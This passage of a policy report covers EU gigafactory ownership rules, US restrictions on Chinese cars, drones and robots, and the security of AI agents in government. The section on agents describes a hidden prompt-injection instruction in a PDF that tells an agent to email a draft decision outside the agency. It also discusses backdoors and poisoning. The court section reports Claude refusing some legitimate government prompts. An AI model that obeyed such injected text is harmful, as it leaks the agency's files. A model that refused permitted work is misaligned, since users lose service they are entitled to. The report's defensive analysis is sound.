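The amended regulation requires EuroHPC JU to restrict or exclude foreign companies whose participation would harm the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security. The tender's strictest ownership rule applies to the coordinator, the company that leads the consortium. It must be registered in the EU, and EU companies or citizens must control it. Officials examine share ownership as well as any veto rights, board seats, loans and commercial contracts that could give an outsider decisive influence. The coordinator must report any change, and EuroHPC JU can end the contract if a company from an ineligible country takes over.

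Other members can come from a list of countries that includes the United States, Britain, Japan, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not China, Russia or Saudi Arabia. The list covers members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and countries with certain technology agreements, including the American-led Pax Silica initiative on supply chains.

The company that hosts and operates the site must be registered in an EU country, but the tender does not appear to require European owners. A European subsidiary of an American company might therefore qualify. That matters because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if the data is stored abroad.

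The tender is unclear about how much protection it requires against such demands. One passage requires the consortium to keep data beyond the legal reach of "ineligible third countries," a group that does not include the United States. Other passages require protection from any non-EU law. A contract should specify which requirement applies before a hospital or ministry puts sensitive files on the machines.

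Several conditions deal with daily operations:

- Qualified staff of the coordinator or host must run the critical systems from inside the EU.
- The consortium can't subcontract core technical work or data processing to companies outside the EU.
- It must screen everyone who uses the computers, including the customers of its tenants.
- A public governance body must approve changes of ownership and any foreign customer that might raise security concerns.

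The largest exception is for anchor customers, the big tenants whose long contracts help pay for construction. They can include American cloud companies, which may run their part of the site under their own rules. User screening still applies to them, but the rules on keeping data in Europe may not.

### What suppliers must accept

A chipmaker can sell to a gigafactory without joining the consortium. The tender doesn't list forbidden brands, but it awards points for a plan that avoids depending on one supplier, complies with export controls and subjects important foreign technology to agreed security procedures. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the hardware can come from Europe or "likeminded countries," which leaves some room to dispute whether a Chinese cooling system or network switch would be allowed.

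The Commission's January 2026 proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act would make supplier rules compulsory. The Commission could identify countries that pose serious cybersecurity concerns, and then bar operators in critical sectors from using high-risk suppliers from those countries in their most important systems. The critical sectors include cloud services and data centers. The European Parliament and national governments must approve the proposal. Most of the debate has been about Chinese companies such as Huawei, so even a strict version would probably do little to reduce dependence on Nvidia.

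### How EU and national reviews divide the work

EU officials check who controls the coordinator, and EuroHPC JU scores the security plan. The Commission also reviews foreign subsidies. Each bidder must report financial contributions of €4 million or more that it received from any non-EU country in the past three years, and the Commission can block an award if subsidies distort competition. If an Emirati state fund joined a consortium, for example, the Commission would mainly check whether the fund's money gave the consortium an unfair advantage, rather than whether it created a spying risk.

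National governments make the final decision on whether a foreign investor may buy into a data center on their territory, though the Commission and other member states can comment on the deal. The rules vary by country; for example, the Netherlands and Germany use different size thresholds. National authorities also issue building permits and enforce most cybersecurity law.

A consortium with sites in four countries could pass one EU ownership check and still face four national reviews when it takes on a new investor. The public governance body would also have to approve a substantial change. Officials would have several chances to catch a problem, but each official may assume that another has examined the investor's links to a foreign government.

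### American chips in European buildings

The tender's list of sample chips contains only products from Nvidia, AMD and Google. Bidders can propose others if they calculate a score, and EuroHPC JU encourages them to add European chips in the second phase, but it doesn't require any. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware. All three companies are American, and their letters can't bind the US government.

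The United States could restrict chip supplies through its export licenses. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have left 17 of the 27 EU countries outside the group of close allies with the easiest access to chips. Greece and Portugal, which are now backing large gigafactories, were among the 17.

The other dependence is on foreign software. The tender expects each site to have European-controlled cloud and AI software working by the fourth year after opening, using open-source programs where possible. Public payments for the first phase last only five years, so the European software might not be ready until most of that money has been spent. An operator that has spent three years training staff and customers on American tools will also find it expensive to switch.

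Still, a gigafactory would give Europe more control than renting from an American cloud company. If the US government ordered that company to stop serving a European ministry, the ministry could lose access within hours. Chips that the consortium owns would keep working. The operator would eventually lack replacement chips, spare parts and software updates, but Europe might have a few years to find another supplier.

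The anchor customers could undo much of this benefit. If an American cloud company rented most of a site and supplied the software, Europeans who used its service would again depend on that company. European ownership of the building would help only if the operator could take over the machines and run them with its own software.

### How strict should the rules be?

Much of the case for strict rules comes from the Commission itself. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a June report in which the Commission listed the EU's five largest cloud providers as all American. The Commission warned that relying on them exposes data to foreign access and could interrupt important services. Supporters of strict rules can also argue that the gigafactories need to offer something Amazon and Microsoft don't. A defense company or hospital may pay extra for a service beyond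 the reach of American law, but probably not for one that an American company runs from a European building.

Open Future's main criticism is that the companies with enough demand to fill a gigafactory will probably include the ones Europe wants to depend on less. It cites the Commission's impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed law to expand European data center capacity. The assessment found that developers often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return. When the Commission announced plans for the law in 2025, it wanted to at least triple capacity within five to seven years. That would be harder without such tenants.

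This is also the best argument for leniency. Banks lend more readily to a project with a large, reliable customer, and few European AI companies could sign a contract for tens of thousands of chips. Requiring European chips now could be worse, since a lab can lose a lot of time by switching too early, as DeepSeek did with Huawei hardware.

The cost of the security rules is hard to separate from the cost of building in Europe. The Commission's report says electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. If a Chinese site paid the 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour available in Inner Mongolia, a 150-megawatt European site paying two or three times as much would spend about $65 million to $130 million more a year at full power. Over five years, that would equal 14% to 29% of the maximum public funding a large site could receive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues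 estimate that a data center takes 18 months longer in Germany than in the United States, but their estimate covers the whole process and does not isolate the effect of security rules.

Public budgets explain the program's delays better than security rules do. In a March letter, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) warned that some governments planned to use the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which required them to sign contracts by June 2026 and pay out the money by August. The tender opened at the end of July, too late for that money unless a government had already transferred it to EuroHPC JU. Relaxing the ownership rules would not have solved this problem. The association asked for more flexible funding.

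EuroHPC JU could therefore tighten the rules on control without insisting on European chips. It could limit the share of a site that anchor customers may exempt from the data rules, and require the operator to show each year that it can run the machines without a foreign company's help. Both conditions might put off some American tenants and raise the cost of borrowing. But public buyers may pay for up to a third of the computing equipment, and without these conditions much of that money could go to sites that are in Europe but largely under foreign control.

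## Connected cars and drones

Someone in another country may be able to change how an American car with a Chinese modem works, and a European data center that runs on American software has a similar weakness. Since January 2025 the United States has made most of its decisions about connected cars, drones and robots before the products go on sale, based mainly on who made them or where.

### The power to ban a class of products

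The Commerce Department's power over foreign technology comes from Executive Order 13873, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Trump, 2019). The order declared a national emergency over information and communications technology and services (ICTS) from "foreign adversaries". In January 2025 the department's list of adversaries consisted of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

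Before prohibiting a transaction, the Secretary of Commerce must find that someone whom an adversary owns, controls or has legal power over designed, developed, made or supplied the technology. The Secretary must also find at least one of these dangers:

- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of such technology in the United States;
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
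- some other unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans.

The last of these is broad enough to cover almost anything the others miss. The Secretary can apply the test to a single deal or write a rule for a whole class of products. With a class rule, officials don't have to prove that each product is dangerous, and companies know in advance what to avoid. Data center developers still lack that certainty, because the department shelved its planned limits on Chinese equipment.

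### What the car rule covers

Cars were the first big test of a class rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain: Connected Vehicles* (2025) prohibits certain Chinese and Russian technology in vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The bureau first considered six systems, including battery management, and settled on two after carmakers and suppliers asked for a narrower rule.

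One is the vehicle connectivity system, the hardware and software a car uses to exchange radio signals above 450 megahertz. It includes cellular, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite links. Even Chinese cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) are exempt, because BIS reasoned that their data has to pass through the connectivity system to leave the car.

The other is the automated driving system, for which the rule covers software but not hardware. The system must be able to do all of the driving for a sustained period, as in a robotaxi, so ordinary lane-keeping is not covered.

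Firmware and most open-source code are exempt for both systems. Software components finished before March 17, 2026, are also exempt, as long as no company under an adversary's control has maintained or altered them since.

A supplier has a forbidden link if it is headquartered or incorporated in China or Russia. It also has one if a Chinese or Russian owner could decide important matters, for example through a dominant minority stake or board seats, even if the owner has never used that power. Employing a Chinese citizen does not give a German supplier a forbidden link.

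Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control face a stricter rule. They can't sell a connected car even if all its software and communication hardware are American, and they can't run a robotaxi service. Nearly every new car has some wireless connection, so the rule bans nearly all their new cars unless BIS gives permission.

| What the rule prohibits | Starting with |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling cars with Chinese or Russian connectivity or automated driving software | Model year 2027 |
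| Sales of connected cars by carmakers under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2027 |
| Importing Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or January 1, 2029 for parts not tied to a model year |

A carmaker must file a Declaration of Conformity at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. In it, the company lists the models, certifies that their software has no forbidden link and that it has investigated its suppliers, and identifies who holds the evidence. An authorized representative signs the declaration, and lying in it is a crime. Hardware importers will file similar declarations once the hardware ban starts. If nothing important has changed, the company can confirm the previous year's declaration.

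BIS dropped its plan to collect full lists of parts and software components. Companies must instead keep their records for ten years and produce them on request. BIS expected about 430 declarations, applications and requests for advice a year and allowed an average of 20 hours for each. That comes to about four full-time reviewers for the whole car industry, so the system depends heavily on carmakers checking their suppliers honestly.

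### A car with a Chinese module

An imaginary American carmaker builds an SUV in Tennessee using a cellular module from a company in Shenzhen, which also wrote the software that manages the connection. Moving production of the module to Vietnam would not remove the link to China, because the supplier has its headquarters there.

In the 2027 model, the carmaker can keep the module and its firmware. It can keep the connection program only if the Shenzhen company finished it before March 17, 2026, and an American firm takes over all later maintenance. Otherwise, the carmaker needs a new program. It then files its declaration for the software.

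For the 2030 model, the carmaker can no longer import the module, so it has to fit and test a replacement or ask for an exception. The SUVs it sold up to the 2029 model year remain legal, and it can still import Shenzhen modules to repair its older cars. Many cars last 15 years or more, so some of these modules could still be in use in the 2040s.

### Asking for permission

A company that can't meet the rule can apply for a "specific authorization". It has to describe the product and the company's owners, and explain how it would keep the Chinese or Russian government from influencing the design or gaining access to the car. BIS aims to decide within 90 days but can take longer. It can impose conditions such as outside audits. If it refuses, the company has 45 days to appeal to the bureau's head. BIS can also publish general authorizations for low-risk cases, but carmakers under Chinese or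 Russian control can't use them.

Ford needed permission to import the Lincoln Nautilus into the United States. According to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters report, engineers in the United States develop the car's software, but a plant in China installs it. Ford applied for an authorization and planned to start importing the 2027 model in January 2027. On December 1, Bea (2026), in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, still listed Ford among the companies that had requested permission.

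Volvo, which the Chinese carmaker Geely controls, received an authorization in May 2026 but still has to meet the rule's technical requirements. BIS doesn't publish its decisions, so competitors can't tell what Volvo promised or how many others have applied. Secrecy protects details of a car's design but also makes it hard to check whether BIS treats similar companies alike.

### What it costs carmakers

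BIS estimated that each company would initially spend $57,000 to $77,000 understanding the rule and investigating its own suppliers, and then $24,000 to $48,000 a year. With 27 to 215 companies affected, the initial cost for the industry would be about $1.5 million to $17 million. These figures cover the paperwork but not the cost of redesigning a car or moving a factory.

Those larger costs have already begun. General Motors told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027, and it will move production of the Buick Envision from China to Kansas starting in 2028. The Italian tire maker Pirelli warned that the rule could bar one of its products because the company has a large Chinese shareholder. Italy's government responded by limiting how many directors the shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli said it would make the product in the United States. AsiaOne also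 cites researchers at the Rhodium Group, who expect the hardware ban to be harder to meet than the software ban.

Congress may go further. Yu (2026) reports in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* that a proposed law would set ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China. A fixed threshold would be easier to apply than BIS's test of who could decide important matters, but it could cover passive investors and miss an owner whose influence comes from a contract.

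### Every new foreign drone

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates drones through their radios. Most electronic devices need its authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and it can't authorize new equipment on its Covered List. National security agencies decide what belongs on the list, and the FCC has to carry out their decisions.

The list used to consist of particular companies. On December 22, 2025, the FCC added essentially all foreign-made drones and their critical components, according to Wiley's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025). The target was widely understood to be China, especially the drone maker DJI, but the listing also applied to drones from allied countries. It covered only new models. The FCC said that stores could keep selling models it had already authorized and that owners could keep flying them.

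In January 2026 the FCC exempted from its Covered List drones and parts that are on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list of approved products or meet the "Buy American" standard for domestic goods. According to *FCC Exempts Certain Drones from Covered List* (Inman, LeBeau and colleagues, 2026), both exemptions end on January 1, 2027. Makers of other drones can apply for conditional approval.

In June the FCC exempted Chinese toy drones from its import ban. The limits for the exemption include a maximum weight of 150 grams, ten minutes of flight and a range of 100 meters, with no camera or network connection (Shepardson, 2026, *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*). In May the FCC had decided that Chinese drones already on sale could receive critical software updates until at least the end of 2028.

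In July the FCC proposed to stop imports and sales of models it had already approved. The proposal names nine companies, including the farm drone maker XAG (sUAS News, *Rupprecht Law*, 2026). In August, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) described plans to cover DJI drones that carry lidar, thermal cameras or aerosol systems, with comments open until September 2. DJI called the change a "total reversal" (TechRadar, *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*). Neither version would ground drones that people already own.

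### Farms, fire crews and the supporters' reply

The features in the FCC's proposal are among the most useful to professionals. Fire crews use thermal cameras to find hot spots and missing people, and an aerosol category could include crop sprayers. If the FCC adopts the proposal, owners will notice the effects mostly when a drone breaks.

For example, a county fire department might own six DJI drones with thermal cameras and replace two a year. The December listing lets it buy the same models again, but the summer proposal would require it to replace its whole fleet, batteries and software within three years and retrain its staff. If approved drones cost twice as much, the same budget would eventually support three drones instead of six. A farmer with a single sprayer has less time to adapt, since a crash at a critical point in the season could ruin part of a harvest.

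Supporters of the ban can reply that the exemptions and the continued use of existing drones already reduce these burdens. They can add that switching gets more expensive with every Chinese drone a department buys, and that dependence on foreign suppliers leaves departments at risk of losing access to parts during a crisis. These arguments are stronger if replacements are available. Until they are, a gradual phase-out for emergency services would sacrifice little security and keep useful equipment in service.

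If software updates stop after 2028 while the drones keep flying, their known flaws will go unpatched, any hacker could exploit them, and the ban will have made those drones less secure.

### What evidence is public

The public evidence that remote control is possible is clearer than the evidence that China has used it. BIS cites an experiment in which security researchers broke into a car's connectivity system by disturbing the voltage of its processor, gaining access to private data and to functions such as acceleration. Such an attack normally requires access to the hardware, which suppliers have but outside hackers rarely do.

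BIS also argues that Chinese and Russian law can compel companies to help the security services, and that China has already planted malicious software in American infrastructure networks. These points concern motive and legal power, but don't show that a carmaker has put a backdoor in a car. On data, BIS says only that some manufacturers may already send vehicle data abroad.

One commenter on the draft rule called the threats hypothetical and pointed out that Chinese firms have good reasons not to provoke a conflict. BIS conceded that many of the risks were "forward-looking" and said it wanted to act before anyone could exploit them. Precaution is reasonable here, since waiting for proof might mean waiting for an attack. But without proof, it is hard to judge the size of the risk, and therefore how much cost is worth bearing to reduce it.

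China's own rules add some evidence that its carmakers could manage exported cars remotely. *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that new cars in China with driver assistance will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. A regulator can have good safety reasons for requiring this, but a carmaker that builds remote management into its cars at home might find it easy to include in its exports.

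For drones, the agencies cited malicious use of the technology and the access that foreign adversaries might gain. The best-documented attacks behind any of the FCC's recent listings involve home routers, which it added in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the agencies cited the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon hacking campaigns. Those attackers exploited weaknesses in routers, but that does not establish that a manufacturer put the weaknesses there.

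### Ban by origin or test each product?

Several carmakers and suppliers asked BIS to accept cybersecurity standards or approve a list of safe components instead. BIS refused to clear products on either basis. It said the standards, including United Nations rules on car cybersecurity and software updates, did not address the risk of a supplier under an adversary's control. It does, however, consider such standards when a company applies for an authorization.

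The best argument for BIS's position is that a remote update can make any test result outdated. Testing also works poorly on automated driving systems, because engineers can't find a line of code that determines how a neural network will react in a given situation. A system with a hidden instruction that responds only to a rare signal could pass thousands of hours of driving tests.

A ban based on country of origin has the opposite weakness, because it excludes a well-protected Chinese product while allowing a poorly protected American one. It also gives Chinese manufacturers little reason to improve their security unless doing so can earn them an exception.

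Origin can also be hard to establish. After companies objected, BIS roughly doubled its estimate of the hours that managers and lawyers would need, partly because tracing suppliers was more complicated than it had expected. A suppliers' association asked whether "a single line of code" from a global team could trigger the restrictions.

The car rule and the drone listing also define origin differently. A German company can sell a cellular module for an American car if neither its owners nor its production has a forbidden link, but its new drone can't get an ordinary FCC authorization, because the December listing applies to every foreign country. The car rule fits a fear of Chinese control much better than the drone listing, which makes more sense if the aim is also to build up American production.

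Broad categories also need correcting. The FCC made its first exemptions for drones about two weeks after listing them. In July 2026, it added connected power inverters, which link solar panels and batteries to the grid, to its list, and the Pentagon narrowed the definition of those inverters in August.

The toy exemption defines low risk by what a drone can do, which suggests a compromise. Regulators could apply origin rules to parts that accept remote commands or updates, and require a security test for everything that connects to a network, including American products. Parts with no connection would be exempt from both. The car rule already nearly does this for Chinese parts, but it does not require a security test for parts from elsewhere.

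### Robots

Restrictions on robots have moved beyond proposals. On July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List in the same notice that listed inverters (FCC, 2026). The category covers mobile robots over 4.4 pounds that navigate at least partly by themselves, have sensors and a network connection, and run on software. It includes humanoid and four-legged robots but excludes fixed factory robots, medical devices, cars and drones.

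Security agencies warned that attackers could use foreign-made robots for surveillance or remote manipulation, according to Nextgov's *FCC blocks approval of new foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026). An FCC fact sheet also cites the risk of depending on foreign supplies and the fear that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots". Existing models can stay on sale. A manufacturer can ask the Pentagon for conditional approval of a new model, but Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* warns that it will have to disclose a great deal about its investors, suppliers and production.

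A robot generally counts as domestic if its maker builds it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its cost. But a component's cost is a poor guide to how much control it gives its maker. A robot built in Ohio could qualify with a cheap Chinese radio, as long as the radio's manufacturer was not on the Covered List. An American-designed robot assembled in Canada would not qualify, even if every part that could receive a command was American.

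Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker, warned investors that its future models might not reach the American market but said its main existing products were still authorized. Analysts quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times predicted that the restrictions would slow American robotics research (Ma (2026), in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). The analysts have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a university laboratory that can't buy the next model may well have to pay more or wait longer. Two days after its decision, the FCC published a collection of endorsements, *What They Are Saying* (2026), which shows that the listing has supporters but doesn't measure its effect on security.

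## AI models and agents on government networks

A connected car takes remote commands mainly from its maker, but an AI agent can also take them from strangers because it acts on what it reads. An agent in a government office reads emails, documents and websites that anyone could have written. American officials spent 2026 working out how to secure such agents. Over the same months, the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, in a dispute over what the military could do with the company's model, Claude.

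### What an agent can reach

An agent consists of at least one AI model and "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools (NIST, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The model chooses a step, such as opening a file or sending an email. The scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next one. Some systems contain several agents that assign each other tasks.

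An agent can reach whatever its accounts and tools can reach. One that drafts letters may need only one folder, but one that handles benefit claims might need case files, an email account and the payment system. CIO Dive reports that many companies adopted agents without fully understanding their flaws or planning for them, which gave hackers new ways into their networks.

Suppose an agency asks an AI agent to summarize 500 public comments on a proposed rule. One comment is a PDF that contains a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the draft decision in the staff mailbox and send it to an outside address. An employee would never notice the instruction, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the employee's request and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the two. If the agent follows the hidden instruction, it sends an ordinary-looking email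 from its own valid account, so a defense that looks for stolen passwords or malicious software may miss it.

In an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. A model that usually resists these attacks may still be unsafe. If a model ignored 99% of hidden instructions and an attacker could make 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one would work would be over 99%.

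NIST lists several defenses. "Least privilege" means giving an agent only the access its task requires, so the agent that summarizes comments would have no access to email. Developers can train a model to follow an "instruction hierarchy," which ranks its operator's orders above anything it finds in a document. They can also divide the work, so that one model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while another has the tools but never reads that text. Another defense is to have a person approve every important action.

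Least privilege is probably the most dependable of these safeguards because it works even when the model is fooled. But it makes the agent less useful, since an agent without email access can't answer emails from the public. Human approval also makes the agent less useful, and a clerk who approves 300 actions a day may stop reading them.

### What NIST asked, and what it has published

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its request on January 8, 2026, and accepted comments until March 9. The center asked 24 main questions about agents that can make lasting changes to systems outside their own. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

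The center was interested in three dangers that come from the model rather than from ordinary software bugs. An outsider can attack the model through hidden instructions or poisoned training data. Someone can build a backdoor into it. And a model that nobody has tampered with can still do harm by pursuing the wrong goal, for instance by meeting the literal terms of a task in a way its user never wanted. A background check on the supplier might help with a backdoor but would not help with a wrong goal.

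The center asked several basic questions that an agency would want answered before installing an agent, including how to undo an agent's unwanted actions, how to update an agent safely, and what a model's developer should tell the companies that build agents on it. It also asked which of those disclosures might help attackers, and whether monitoring agents would raise legal or privacy problems.

In October the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents exceed their instructions (NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026)). Later that month NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on how agents should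 prove who they are and what they are allowed to do. When an agent uses an employee's account, the records don't show which of them acted. If the agent has its own account, an administrator can limit or cancel its access without locking out the employee.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the most detailed publication, is a draft list of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they occur. The draft concentrates on agents and has a new index of attacks on them, according to NIST's November 9 bulletin (NIST, 2026). Comments close on December 18.

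An agency could use the list to check whether a supplier has considered each kind of attack, but not to pass or fail a product. NIST intends the list to inform later standards. Ten months after the request, a department that wanted to buy an agent had better vocabulary and more advice, but NIST had no test that the agent had to pass.

### How US agencies approve an AI supplier

Agencies instead rely on approvals that mostly predate agents. Claude's history, which the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out, shows how many there are:

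- The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects.
- In June 2025 Claude received high-level authorization under FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services, and matching approval for sensitive but unclassified military work.
- Before each new Claude model goes into use on military systems, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security and its behavior. The testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models.

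These checks cover the company, the cloud and the model. The office that installs an agent still has to decide which files and accounts to connect it to, and a poor choice can create a security risk even if all three pass. Tests of the model can also miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances.

Approval led to substantial government business for Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years, and in August the government's purchasing agency arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government. The Pentagon had not recorded any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

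### OpenClaw in China

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. In 2026, central bodies in China reportedly restricted its use, while some local governments subsidized it.

The two policies don't necessarily conflict. A central ministry may mainly want to protect its own files, while a city may want local companies to build products on a popular program. But subsidies could lead companies that hold government documents to use the agent, and a hidden instruction could make an agent on a contractor's laptop leak those documents.

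China's cybersecurity review is poorly suited to this kind of software because it normally starts with a purchase contract, and users can download a free program without one. Even if regulators approved OpenClaw, the user would still choose the model behind it, and that choice may determine whether the data leaves the country. Restricting where people can use the program is cruder than reviewing it, but it doesn't require a supplier's cooperation.

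### The dispute over weapons and surveillance

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the contract, not a fault in the software. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself could pick a target and launch a strike.

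In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance laws were written before AI made new kinds of surveillance possible. Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department.

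On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the administration's power grid measures, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is necessary.

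Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began cutting ties within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the Savannah River Site, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

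### Two laws and two courts

On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the department soon gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because Congress requires challenges under the newer law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
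|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense law for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of sabotage, taking data, or other manipulation |
| Notice | An explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which can wait in an emergency |
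| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27, 2026 | Lost on September 25, 2026 |

Both laws allow an exclusion only if the Secretary finds in writing that it is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### The August ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found the Section 3252 designation unlawful. She reasoned that Congress wrote the law to stop hidden sabotage by hostile actors, and that a company does not commit such sabotage by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before the designation.

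Much of the ruling concerns a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, the main written justification for the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that this was impossible. A copy of Claude on a military system does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read the prompts that soldiers enter. To change Claude's behavior, the company has to train and deliver a new model, which the Pentagon can test first.

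The government then changed its argument. In a court declaration of March 17, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the danger of updates, and the government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that the only difference was that the department didn't trust Anthropic.

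The Pentagon's procedure also weakened its case. Under its rules, the under secretary for intelligence is responsible for the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The file contained no discussion of a milder measure. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

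Lin found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside. The Pentagon could still use its ordinary procedures to stop buying Claude. The government had already admitted that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with the company.

Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief on the government's side, argued the Pentagon's case the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses.

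### The September ruling for the Pentagon

A month later, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and to follow a written set of principles, which the majority considered manipulation under the law.

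The judges gave two pieces of evidence that this could affect the government. One was that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. Lin describes an example from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem.

The other was a disagreement over a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which an Anthropic executive had questioned. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The majority thought the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Lin noted that, before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object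 to that use.

Although Anthropic argued that it can't touch a model after delivery, the majority responded that the company shapes each new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber." The judges also accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the slow and uncertain work of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They found no retaliation, concluding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy. They considered any failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic later contested the decision and Hegseth rejected its arguments on June 3.

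Both rulings can be correct because the courts were interpreting different laws. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from largely the same events.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). In her later dissent, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires deliberate deception or subversion. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces limits on how customers use its product.

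She also worried that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also supports a narrower reading and criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to other kinds of threat.

### Is a supplier's influence over its model a security risk?

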